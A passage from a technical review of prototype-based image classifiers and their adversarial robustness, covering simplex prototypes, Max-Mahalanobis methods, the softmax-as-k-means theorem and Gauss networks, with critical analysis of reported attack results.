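Orthogonal prototypes, such as one-hot vectors, are 1.41$r$ apart regardless of the number of classes. Simplex prototypes are farther apart by about 5% for ten classes and 0.5% for a hundred, so the choice hardly affects the separation when there are many classes.

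A simplex in $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d+1$ classes. *Fix Your Features* (2019) describes two alternatives for larger numbers of classes. The first puts two prototypes on each axis, at opposite ends, which makes room for $2d$ classes. The second puts prototypes at the corners of a cube, which makes room for $2^d$. A ten-dimensional cube has enough corners for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but neighbouring corners would be only 0.63$r$ apart. *Regular Polytope Networks* (2021) reports that fixing the last layer in this way does not reduce accuracy and often improves it slightly.

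For other combinations of classes and dimensions, the best placement is in general an unsolved mathematical problem, so Mettes and colleagues used gradient descent to spread the prototypes out before training. On CIFAR-100, their networks reached 65.0% accuracy with 100 feature dimensions and 63.0% with 25, compared with 62.1% for one-hot prototypes in 100 dimensions. Their closest two prototypes were slightly nearer to each other than one-hot vectors are, so the improvement did not come from a wider minimum gap. A true simplex would have fitted into the 100 dimensions, but gradient descent did not find it.

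A designer can also encourage the simplex arrangement with a penalty instead of fixing it in advance. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty that grows as the inner products between the last layer's weight vectors move away from those of a simplex. Ordinary networks also tend toward the simplex late in training, a tendency researchers call neural collapse.

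### Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis

Pang, Du and Zhu started from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian cloud and assigns a point to the class most likely to have produced it. All the clouds have the same shape. The natural measure of separation between them is the Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary distance after rescaling the space to make the clouds round. Let $\Delta$ be this distance between two equally common classes. The expected distance from a random member of one class to the boundary with the other is then

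$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-\Delta^2/8} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\Big[1 - 2\Phi\big(-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression always increases with $\Delta$ and is very close to $\Delta/2$ once the clouds are well separated. Pang, Du and Zhu define a classifier's robustness as the smallest of these expected distances over all pairs of classes. For centres of limited length, it is greatest (to this approximation) when the centres form a simplex. They call a mixture of round clouds around such centres a Max-Mahalanobis distribution.

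Photographs do not form Gaussian clouds in pixel space, so the method, MM-LDA, trains a network to produce such clouds in feature space. It fixes the simplex centres and, for equally common classes, computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2/2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2/2}} = \frac{e^{\mu_y \cdot \phi(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\mu_k \cdot \phi(x)}} .$$

The second form follows because all the centres have the same length. It is an ordinary softmax layer with frozen weights and no offsets, and the network trains on cross-entropy as usual. The theorem applies to distances in feature space, where the clouds now lie. Pang, Du and Zhu say that robustness there leads to robustness in pixel space, but they do not prove it. The method also does not limit the network's Lipschitz constant.

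They set $r = 10$ after cross-validation on CIFAR-10. A smaller radius makes the clouds overlap, while a much larger one increases the network's weights and encourages overfitting. With ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, MM-LDA's clean accuracy was 99.65% on MNIST and 91.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.62% and 92.87% for an ordinary softmax layer. On 20 versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, MM-LDA was more accurate than softmax on almost all of them.

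The next table shows percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, first with the ordinary layer and then with MM-LDA. The attack budgets are $\ell_\infty$ distances, given as fractions of the full pixel range. The last column shows results for a version of BIM that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Budget | FGSM | BIM | BIM, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
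| 0.04 | 20.0 → 91.3 | 5.5 → 91.2 | 0.2 → 70.0 |
| 0.12 | 10.2 → 90.7 | 4.1 → 90.1 | 0.3 → 42.5 |
| 0.20 | 10.7 → 89.5 | 4.2 → 89.7 | 0.6 → 31.2 |

These figures are implausibly good. A budget of 0.20 is more than six times the usual 8/255, yet BIM lowered accuracy by only about two points. The targeted attack was far more effective, even though causing a specific misclassification is harder than causing any misclassification.

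The softmax formula explains the pattern. With $r = 10$ and ten classes, an image whose features sit on the correct prototype has a correct logit about 111 higher than the rest. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers that networks usually compute with. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is therefore exactly zero, so neither FGSM nor BIM can move the image. A targeted attack instead lowers the cross-entropy for a wrong class, and the gradient of that loss is large because the class has a probability near zero.

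The C&W attack, which works directly on the logits, fooled both networks on nearly every image, but it needed larger perturbations against MM-LDA. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion rose from 0.67 to 2.80 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. This suggests a real gain in robustness, but a much smaller one than the table implies.

### Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The successor to MM-LDA keeps its prototypes and drops the softmax from training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss:

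$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2 .$$

This is center loss with fixed simplex prototypes in place of moving ones, and with no second term to balance against it. The loss for an image depends only on its own class's prototype, since the other prototypes are already in place. If the network sent every image to the same point, the lowest possible loss with balanced classes would be $r^2/2$, reached at the centre of the sphere. This is 50 at the radius of 10 that Pang and colleagues kept. At test time the network uses the nearest-prototype rule.

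With ten classes, MM-LDA assigns 99.99% probability to the correct class even when an image's features lie only a tenth of the way from the origin to the correct prototype. The loss is then about 0.0001, so training barely moves the features closer. MMC gives the same image a loss of 40.5, and its pull toward the prototype weakens only as the features approach it.

A simplex makes every pair of classes equally distant, so a cat is as far from a dog as from a truck. Pang and colleagues suspected that this might be too rigid for harder datasets. They suggested letting each prototype move a little, or arranging the prototypes as a tree, with the 20 groups of related classes in CIFAR-100 far apart and the five classes within each group closer together. They did not test either variant. Mettes and colleagues provide some evidence for the second idea. They used the similarity of class names to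 place their prototypes, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.7% to 37.0% with only five feature dimensions.

### The sample-density argument

Pang and colleagues justify dropping softmax with an argument about how densely the training images fill feature space. They define the sample density near a point as the number of training images whose features fall in a thin region around it, divided by the region's volume. The region is the shell where the loss lies between two nearby values, $c$ and $c + \Delta c$. Training moves features from higher loss to lower. They assume that the density is about the same wherever the loss is the same.

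A softmax loss depends only on differences between logits. Pang and colleagues simplify it by keeping only the correct class and the wrong class with the highest logit. For ordinary cross-entropy and for MM-LDA, each contour of the simplified loss is then a flat plane parallel to the boundary between the two classes. Features can lie anywhere on that plane without changing the loss, which keeps falling however far they move from the boundary.

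Some softmax losses, such as the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss (L-GM), also give each class its own spread. L-GM learns the class centres and spreads together. Here the loss contours are spheres. If the correct class has a wider spread than the other class, the square of the sphere's radius grows in proportion to $|\log c|$ as the loss $c$ approaches zero. The best-classified images therefore lie on ever larger spheres, and their density falls toward zero. If the correct class has the narrower spread, the loss cannot reach zero.

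For MMC the contours are spheres around the prototype, and a lower loss means a smaller sphere. In $d$ dimensions, Pang and colleagues derive the density

$$\text{density} \;\propto\; \frac{N_k \, p_k(c)}{c^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$ and $p_k$ is the distribution of their loss values. They conclude that the density shoots up as the loss approaches zero. They also point out that the softmax formula has a smaller count on top, since it includes only images that share both a class and a strongest rival. With $N$ training images in all, that is $N/K^2$ on average instead of $N/K$. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, it comes to fewer than two images per pair.

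Pang and colleagues claim more than their argument supports. Their result about features spreading out requires the two classes to have different spreads, so it covers L-GM but not ordinary cross-entropy or MM-LDA. For those two, they show only that the loss does not control the density. They also concede that batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values, keeps features from moving off to infinity in practice.

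The formula for MMC does not specify $p_k(c)$, which can cancel the effect of the denominator. If the features of a class formed a round Gaussian cloud around the prototype, the number of images in each shell would shrink toward the centre about as fast as the shell's volume, and the density would level off. (The exact exponent is $(d-2)/2$, because equal steps in loss are not equal steps in radius, but this hardly matters in high dimensions.) MMC rewards compact classes, but how compact they become depends on the training.

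### From dense features to robustness

The remaining step, from density to robustness, is an analogy with a result about how much data robust learning needs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in $n$ dimensions. They set the noise so that one training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by $\epsilon$, the number of examples required for the same error rises to roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{n}$. No learning algorithm can reach that error with fewer examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

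They saw a similar shortage on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Pang and colleagues reasoned that if CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust learning, packing their features closely together might provide enough examples locally. They present this as an intuition, without proving it.

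The theorem's examples are drawn independently, so each one adds information about where the classes lie. MMC only rearranges the features of the same 50,000 training images, which adds no such information. The lower bound also covers every procedure that turns training examples into a classifier, including one that first trains a feature extractor. Dense features therefore cannot reduce the number of examples needed in the Gaussian model.

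Schmidt and colleagues found a case in which the right features help. In their second model, every coordinate of an example is either $+1$ or $-1$. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but if each coordinate is first rounded to the nearer of the two values, one example is enough again. This works because rounding turns $x + \delta$ back into $x$ for every attack with $\epsilon < 1$. A similar thresholding layer made robust learning easier on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise concludes that the extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution.

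Rounding helps by cancelling the perturbation, but the MMC loss has no term that does this. A network could memorise the training set and place every image exactly on its prototype. The loss would then be zero and the density infinite, but $\phi(x + \delta)$ could still be anywhere. Mustafa and colleagues' polytope argument also leaves $\phi(x + \delta)$ unconstrained.

### Results on clean and attacked images

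Pang and colleagues compared MMC with other losses on ResNet-32. For MNIST, they published only a plot of features under attack, not accuracies. The CIFAR-10 results below are in percent. The last four rows are for models trained adversarially using ten-step PGD with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. The number after "PGD" is the number of attack steps.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 untargeted, 8/255 | PGD-10 targeted, 8/255 | PGD-50 untargeted, 8/255 | PGD-50 targeted, 8/255 | PGD-50 untargeted, 16/255 | PGD-50 targeted, 16/255 |
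|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | ≤1 | 3.6 | ≤1 | 2.6 | ≤1 |
| Center loss | 92.8 | 4.4 | ≤1 | 4.3 | ≤1 | 2.9 | ≤1 |
| MM-LDA | 92.4 | 16.5 | ≤1 | 9.7 | ≤1 | 5.5 | ≤1 |
| L-GM | 92.5 | 19.8 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| MMC, random prototypes | 92.3 | 29.2 | 43.5 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| MMC | 92.7 | 36.0 | 48.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 13.4 |
| Targeted adversarial, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 49.7 | 70.6 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 16.0 | 31.2 |
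| Targeted adversarial, MMC | 83.0 | 54.8 | 69.2 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Untargeted adversarial, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 55.4 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Untargeted adversarial, MMC | 81.8 | 56.3 | 70.8 | 55.0 | 70.1 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

MMC lost almost no clean accuracy, needed little extra computation, and was more accurate under attack than every other method without adversarial training. The table also shows that MM-LDA is much less robust than its 2018 results suggested. It had kept 91% accuracy under BIM at a budget of 0.04, but targeted PGD with a smaller budget reduced its accuracy to 1% or less.

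Center loss gained less than one point over cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between making classes compact and keeping them apart. However, they used the settings from the original face recognition paper, which gave center loss a far smaller weight than Agarwal and colleagues had used, so the comparison may understate how much it can help.

Training with random prototypes on the same sphere gave about three-quarters of MMC's accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD. Pang and colleagues infer that dense features account for most of the gain and the simplex arrangement of the prototypes for the rest. This inference holds only if the attacks measured robustness properly.

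### The attacks they adapted

Pang and colleagues changed what PGD optimises because they knew that attacking the cross-entropy would be a poor test of a network that was not trained on it. Their untargeted attack maximises $\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2$, which pushes the features away from the correct prototype. The targeted version minimises the squared distance to a chosen wrong prototype. In the notes to their code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, they tell users to make this change by hand inside the attack library, which otherwise runs the weaker cross-entropy attack.

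The untargeted objective is flawed because features can move away from the correct prototype without approaching any other. At $2\mu_y$, for example, they are one radius from the correct prototype but more than twice as far from all the others, so the classification is still correct. A better objective also rewards moving closer to the nearest wrong prototype. Pang and colleagues describe this version as the best choice for causing a wrong label, but they used it only in the C&W attack. At the 16/255 budget, their targeted attack left MMC with lower accuracy than their untargeted one (13.4% against 17.5%), which should not happen if the untargeted attack works well.

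Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 also lowered MMC's accuracy under untargeted PGD, from 36.0% to 24.8%. Pang and colleagues found no further decline at 100 or 200 steps and took this as convergence. But an attack can converge while optimizing a poor objective, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reported accuracy below 0.5% after attacking toward each wrong prototype in turn.

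The C&W attack results already suggested that MMC's robustness was modest. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to cause a wrong label was 0.07 with cross-entropy, 0.17 with MMC and 0.63 with targeted adversarial training. The MMC figure is more than double the cross-entropy figure, but only about a third of the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

Pang and colleagues ran a gradient-free test with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by querying the network at many randomly perturbed inputs. Under untargeted SPSA at 8/255, accuracy was 56.9% with MMC and 1.2% with cross-entropy. Increasing the number of queries per estimate from 128 to 8,192 reduced accuracy with MMC to 37.0%, close to the 36.0% under ten-step PGD. Pang and colleagues interpreted this agreement as evidence against gradient masking. It suggests that the white-box gradients were accurate, but SPSA used the same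 flawed objective, so the test could not show that a better objective would succeed. They also report that MMC resisted adversarial images transferred from other networks, which is weak evidence for the same reason as in Mustafa and colleagues' tests.

MMC improved accuracy on images with non-adversarial distortions. Accuracy rose from 52.0% with cross-entropy to 69.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 83.5% to 87.2% on images rotated by up to 30 degrees. Targeted adversarial training with cross-entropy reached 82.2% on the noisy images but only 76.0% on the rotated ones.

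On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 71.9% with MMC and 72.9% with cross-entropy. Ten-step untargeted PGD reduced accuracy to 23.4% with MMC, 8.0% with cross-entropy and 10.2% with center loss. SPSA reduced it further, to 15.8% with MMC and 1.9% with cross-entropy. SPSA may have been more effective because ten steps of PGD were too few. Such a gap normally suggests gradient masking, but it appeared on every network in this comparison, including the one trained with cross-entropy.

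Pang and colleagues also argue that MMC makes better use of deeper networks. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since moving from 32 to 110 layers raised accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD from 24.8% to 31.4%. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered accuracy under that attack from 21.9% to 16.5%, although it raised accuracy under the targeted attack.

### MMC with adversarial training

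Combining MMC with adversarial training addresses the gap in the density argument, because the loss then applies to attacked images as well. Let $x'$ be an attacked version of $x$. If the network trains on both, the two losses together limit how far the attack moves the features:

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2 + \lVert \phi(x') - \mu_y \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2 .$$

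Pang and colleagues give this inequality as a reason to expect the two methods to work well together. But their published training commands use only attacked images, so the first term was missing from those runs. The limit also covers only the training images and the perturbations that PGD finds during training.

The measured benefit depended heavily on the kind of adversarial training. When the training attack was untargeted PGD, switching from cross-entropy to MMC raised accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD at 8/255 from 53.9% to 55.0%, and clean accuracy from 80.9% to 81.8%. When the training attack was targeted PGD, the switch raised robust accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

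When the attack's perturbation budget was twice the one used in training, the MMC network with targeted adversarial training had 45.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for its cross-entropy counterpart and 27.7% for the MMC network with untargeted training. Pang and colleagues present the 45.1% as better robustness to attacks not used in training. But doubling the budget lowered the targeted network's accuracy by only about 8 points, compared with 27 for the untargeted one, so the attack may have worked less well on the targeted network.

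## 2020: softmax read as k-means, and centroids recomputed from the data

The methods of 2016 to 2019 added prototypes to a softmax classifier or replaced it with them. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, proved that an ordinary softmax classifier already has prototypes. Its last layer assigns every input to the nearest of $K$ points, one for each class, all at the same distance from the origin. From this they derived a lower bound on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, and they proposed retraining finished networks around their class means.

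### The prototypes inside a softmax layer

Suppose the last layer has no offsets, so the network picks the class $k$ with the largest $w_k \cdot \phi(x)$. (A layer with offsets can be written the same way by adding a feature that always equals 1, whose weights are the offsets.) Hess and colleagues' proof assumes that the feature space has at least $K-1$ dimensions and has three steps.

1. Find a vector $v$ that gives all the shifted weights $w_k + v$ the same length. Setting $\lVert w_1 + v \rVert^2 = \lVert w_l + v \rVert^2$ and cancelling $\lVert v \rVert^2$ leaves $2(w_1 - w_l) \cdot v = \lVert w_l \rVert^2 - \lVert w_1 \rVert^2$. There is one such equation for each class after the first, so $K-1$ linear equations determine $v$.
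2. Call the shifted weights $\mu_k = w_k + v$. Replacing $w_k$ with $\mu_k$ adds the same number, $v \cdot \phi(x)$, to every class's score, so the ranking of the classes stays the same.
3. Expand the squared distance, $\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2 = \lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2 - 2\mu_k \cdot \phi(x) + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2$. The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last because of step 1. The class with the highest score is therefore the one with the nearest $\mu_k$:

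$$\arg\max_k \; w_k \cdot \phi(x) \;=\; \arg\max_k \; \mu_k \cdot \phi(x) \;=\; \arg\min_k \; \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

For example, with a single feature and two classes whose weights are 1 and 5, $v$ is $-3$ and the prototypes are $-2$ and $2$. Both rules choose the second class exactly when the feature is positive.

Even with enough dimensions, $v$ is guaranteed to exist only if the differences $w_1 - w_l$ are linearly independent. For example, three weight vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 that point the same way in a plane have no solution, because no circle passes through three points on a line. The middle class never wins in that classifier. Trained weights are unlikely to line up like this, but the theorem does not cover a network with 512 features and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which has too few dimensions. *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) extends the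 theorem from the chosen class to the probabilities, which take the same form as in convolutional prototype learning (2018), with $\gamma = \tfrac12$. If the last layer has offsets, the $\mu_k$ generally need different lengths to match them.

The title of the 2020 paper overstates its theorem, which covers only the assignment step of k-means, not the step that updates the centres. Hess and colleagues call the $\mu_k$ "centroids", but nothing in softmax training makes them the means of their classes, and Singh and colleagues expect the centroids and the class means to differ. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (2023) examines another published proof, which claims that softmax training and k-means are equivalent, and finds that it leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula. With the denominator restored, the loss no longer reduces to a sum of squared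 distances, and the method behaves more like a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin.

Cross-entropy also rewards the network for moving features outward past their prototype, which k-means would count as error. Since the $\mu_k$ all have the same length, each class occupies a cone that starts at the origin, and an image's features can move outward along the cone forever without changing class, while softmax confidence keeps rising. For example, if two classes have their prototypes at $1$ and $-1$ on a line, a feature exactly on the first prototype gets a probability of 88% for that class, while a feature at $5$ gets 99.995%.

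### A lower bound on the perturbation

The second theorem concerns an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $k$ and an altered image $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ that it assigns to class $l$. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. The triangle inequality, applied at the altered image's features, gives

$$\lVert \mu_l - \mu_k \rVert \le \lVert \phi(\tilde{x}) - \mu_l \rVert + \lVert \phi(\tilde{x}) - \mu_k \rVert .$$

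Applied again, together with the definition of $L$, it limits the last term:

$$\lVert \phi(\tilde{x}) - \mu_k \rVert \le \lVert \phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x) \rVert + \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert \le L \lVert \delta \rVert + \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert .$$

Substituting the second line into the first and solving for the size of the perturbation gives the bound:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert \mu_l - \mu_k \rVert - \lVert \phi(\tilde{x}) - \mu_l \rVert - \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert}{L} .$$

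Hess and colleagues use this formula to identify three causes of fragility: the network amplifies small changes too much, the prototypes are too close together, or one of the two images lies far from its prototype. The table shows three cases.

| Case | Distance between prototypes | Original image to its prototype | Altered image to the wrong prototype | $L$ | Bound on $\lVert \delta \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
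| Starting example | 10 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 0.1 |
| All features and prototypes multiplied by ten | 100 | 40 | 10 | 500 | 0.1 |
| Altered image lands far from both prototypes | 10 | 4 | 12 | 50 | −0.12 |

The second row shows the earlier point about scale in numbers. $L$ grows along with the distances, so the attacker needs a perturbation of the same size as before.

The third row shows a more serious limitation. Its lower bound is negative, which excludes nothing because no perturbation has a size below zero. The attacker only has to cross the boundary of the cone, and may do so far from every prototype. The bound also depends on where the altered image lands, so nobody can compute it before an attack. The margin $D/2 - r$ from the basic geometric argument holds wherever the image lands. In the starting example it gives $(5 - 4)/50 = 0.02$, while the larger figure of 0.1 applies only to attacks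 that land within one unit of the wrong prototype.

The theorem can still be put to use if a classifier refuses to label any input whose features lie further than $\rho$ from all the prototypes. An attack that escapes rejection must then bring the features within $\rho$ of a wrong prototype, which takes a perturbation of at least $(D - \rho - r)/L$. This bound is positive when the classes are compact and the threshold is strict. Hess and colleagues built their new classifier around a score that permits this kind of rejection.

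They did not measure $L$ for any network. Computing it exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, and they note that the available estimates can be far too high. The theorem does not imply that networks with a small Lipschitz constant map data closer to the prototypes, although their abstract says they prove this. A network that sends every image to the same point has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the smallest possible, but that point cannot be close to every prototype.

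### Are orthogonal prototypes the farthest apart?

Hess and colleagues remark that points at equal distance from the origin are farthest apart when they are orthogonal. For two prototypes of length $r$,

$$\lVert \mu_k - \mu_l \rVert^2 = 2r^2 - 2\,\mu_k \cdot \mu_l ,$$

so the distance grows as the inner product falls. If no coordinate can be negative, the inner product cannot fall below zero, and orthogonal prototypes, at $1.41r$, are indeed the best possible. Without that restriction the inner product can be negative. Two prototypes can then sit at opposite ends of a diameter, $2r$ apart, and for larger numbers of classes the simplex arrangement beats the orthogonal one.

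The restriction holds for the features of many networks because their extractors end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Hess and colleagues point out that the prototypes in the theorem can have negative coordinates, so the restriction does not hold for them.

They also argue that softmax confidence reaches its maximum only with orthogonal prototypes, so that training for confidence also separates the classes. But any two different prototypes of equal length, even nearly identical ones, allow confidence arbitrarily close to 1 if the features are long enough. For example, if two prototypes of length 1 are only 10 degrees apart, features of length 1,000 that point along the first one produce a confidence above 99.999%.

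### Gauss networks

Their proposed remedy, centroid-based tailoring, starts from a network that has already had ordinary training. It first sets each prototype to the mean of its class's features,

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \phi(x_i),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training images in the class. It then holds these centroids still and trains the feature extractor to minimise $\sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2$. Hess and colleagues use class means instead of the prototypes from their theorem because a network that ends in a ReLU could never bring its features to a point with negative coordinates. A class mean, being an average of real feature vectors, has none.

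The resulting "Gauss network" scores class $k$ by

$$g_k(x) = e^{-\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2} .$$

The score is 1 at the centroid, 0.37 one unit away and 0.02 two units away. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to sum to one, so an input that resembles nothing in the training data can score close to zero for every class. The predicted class is still the one with the nearest centroid.

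These scores depend on the scale of feature space. An image four units from its centroid scores about 0.0000001. Dividing all the features and centroids by ten puts it 0.4 units away and raises its score to 0.85 without changing any decision. A high Gauss confidence on its own therefore does not measure how easily an attacker can change the label.

### What stops the centroids from collapsing

The two steps resemble one round of k-means with the labels as the assignment. Hess and colleagues justify the choice of class means by saying that the k-means objective both tightens the classes and spreads them apart. For points that stand still this is correct, because the total scatter around the overall mean $m$ splits into two parts,

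$$\sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - m \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2 + \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - m \rVert^2 .$$

If the total scatter of the features is fixed, reducing the scatter within classes increases the scatter between them. But a network that can change its features can reduce the total scatter instead, without increasing the scatter between classes.

Within a single round the centroids act as fixed prototypes, which prevents a collapse. The algorithm as printed stops after one round and never recomputes the centroids from the retrained features. Repeating it could let the classes merge. When an image could belong to either of two classes, squared error is lowest if the network places it at the average of the two centroids, weighted by the probability of each class. If the network gives every image of two classes a 90% probability of belonging to its own class and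 10% to the other, each class's images land a tenth of the way toward the other centroid. The new means are then 80% as far apart as the old ones, and after ten such rounds the distance is 11% of the original. If the network can fit every training label perfectly, the features reach their centroids and the means stop moving. The repeated procedure therefore relies on a good fit to the training data, and it has no term that would push the classes apart again if they began to merge.

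Researchers who cluster unlabelled data with neural networks met the same problem earlier. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards K-means-friendly Spaces*, note that a network can perfectly minimise a clustering loss on its own by mapping every input to zero. They added a second network that has to reconstruct the input from its features, which it cannot do if all the features are equal. *Deep k-Means* (2018) notes that the first network can still shrink all the features if the second enlarges them again. Penalising large weights prevents this in principle, but the penalty made no difference in the paper's experiments, so the shrinking may not matter much in practice. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes another failure, in which nearly all images end up in a few clusters and the network learns to give the same output for every input. Labels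 prevent this failure, but a network trained with labels can still shrink its features.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related classifier that recomputes its centroids throughout training and has the opposite problem. It also scores each class by a Gaussian of the distance to the class's centroid. Each centroid is a running average, to which every mini-batch contributes between 0.1% and 1%. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it pulls features toward the correct centroid and pushes them away from all the others. This push moved the centroids further out with every mini-batch, and the researchers had to penalise large weights to stop it.

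Van Amersfoort and colleagues wanted to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and they did not test attacks. Their work is still relevant to Gauss networks because they found that a distance score alone did not reliably recognise such inputs. A network can map very different inputs to the same point, which they call feature collapse, so an unfamiliar input can land on a centroid. To counter this, they added a penalty, which centroid-based tailoring lacks, that keeps the length of the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input near 1, so that the scores are neither too insensitive nor too sensitive to changes in the input.

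### One-pixel attacks on Gauss networks

Hess and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 three times each on CIFAR-10 and converted every network into a Gauss network. They ran the one-pixel attack on 500 test images. Each cell shows the ordinary network first and the Gauss network second. Confidences are softmax probabilities for the ordinary networks and Gaussian scores for the Gauss networks.

| Network, run | Clean accuracy | Mean confidence, clean images | One-pixel success rate | Mean confidence, successful attacks |
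|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 1 | 92.5% → 92.7% | 0.97 → 0.70 | 52% → 13% | 0.84 → 0.59 |
| VGG16, 2 | 93.0% → 93.1% | 0.97 → 0.78 | 44% → 16% | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| VGG16, 3 | 92.8% → 93.0% | 0.97 → 0.81 | 52% → 18% | 0.81 → 0.68 |
| ResNet18, 1 | 94.4% → 94.2% | 0.98 → 0.74 | 34% → 5% | 0.77 → 0.61 |
| ResNet18, 2 | 94.8% → 94.8% | 0.98 → 0.76 | 33% → 7% | 0.76 → 0.49 |
| ResNet18, 3 | 95.0% → 94.8% | 0.98 → 0.76 | 34% → 7% | 0.79 → 0.63 |

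The attack's success rate fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Hess and colleagues write in their introduction that such networks consistently reach higher accuracy, but this holds only for VGG16. The improvement appears in all six runs, whereas most earlier prototype defences were tested with less repetition.

Hess and colleagues class an input as an outlier when its highest Gaussian score is below 0.1, and their discussion implies that they did not count an attack as successful if it ended below this threshold. The ordinary networks could not benefit from the same rule, because with ten classes the highest softmax probability is always at least 0.1. If the Gauss network may reject attacked images, the clean images it rejects should count against its clean accuracy, but the clean accuracies do not seem to reflect this. The paper also doesn't report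 how many clean images fell below the threshold. Their average score of 0.70 would allow any share from none to a third of the clean images to fall below it.

They anticipated part of this objection. In their plots, the scores of successful attacks on Gauss networks spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, while softmax confidences for successful attacks on ordinary networks are mostly above 0.5. They conclude that low average confidence does not explain the lower success rates. If the even spread continues below 0.1, the threshold excludes only about a tenth of the successful attacks, so a reported success rate of 18% would be 20% without it. But if the plots leave out the rejected attacks, many of those attacks could have scores just below the threshold without appearing in the plots.

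Another reason for caution is that center loss, which also pulls features toward class centres, barely changed accuracy under the one-pixel attack in Agarwal and colleagues' earlier CIFAR-10 tests. If compact classes were enough to stop the attack, center loss should have helped too. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in training and attack strength, but it suggests that the Gaussian score, rather than compactness, may have made the difference. The one-pixel attack selects pixel changes by their effect on the network's scores, and Hess and colleagues do not specify which score they used. If the search only lowered the correct class's Gaussian score, it could do so by pushing the features away from every centroid, which may leave the predicted label unchanged, and the attack would then count as a failure.

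### FGSM on MNIST

Hess and colleagues used FGSM on MNIST because its digits are much less vulnerable to one-pixel attacks. As the step size grew, accuracy eventually collapsed for all networks, but it fell more slowly for the Gauss networks, and the gap widened. On large distortions, the ordinary networks' confidence in their wrong answers approached 0.98, while the Gauss networks' approached 0.56, which was also the Gauss networks' average confidence on clean images. So the Gaussian score, which was introduced to separate attacked images from clean ones, no longer did so at large distortions.

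FGSM is a weak test for a network of this kind. The gradient of the squared distance to the centroid is

$$\nabla_x \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2 = 2 J^\top \big(\phi(x) - \mu_y\big),$$

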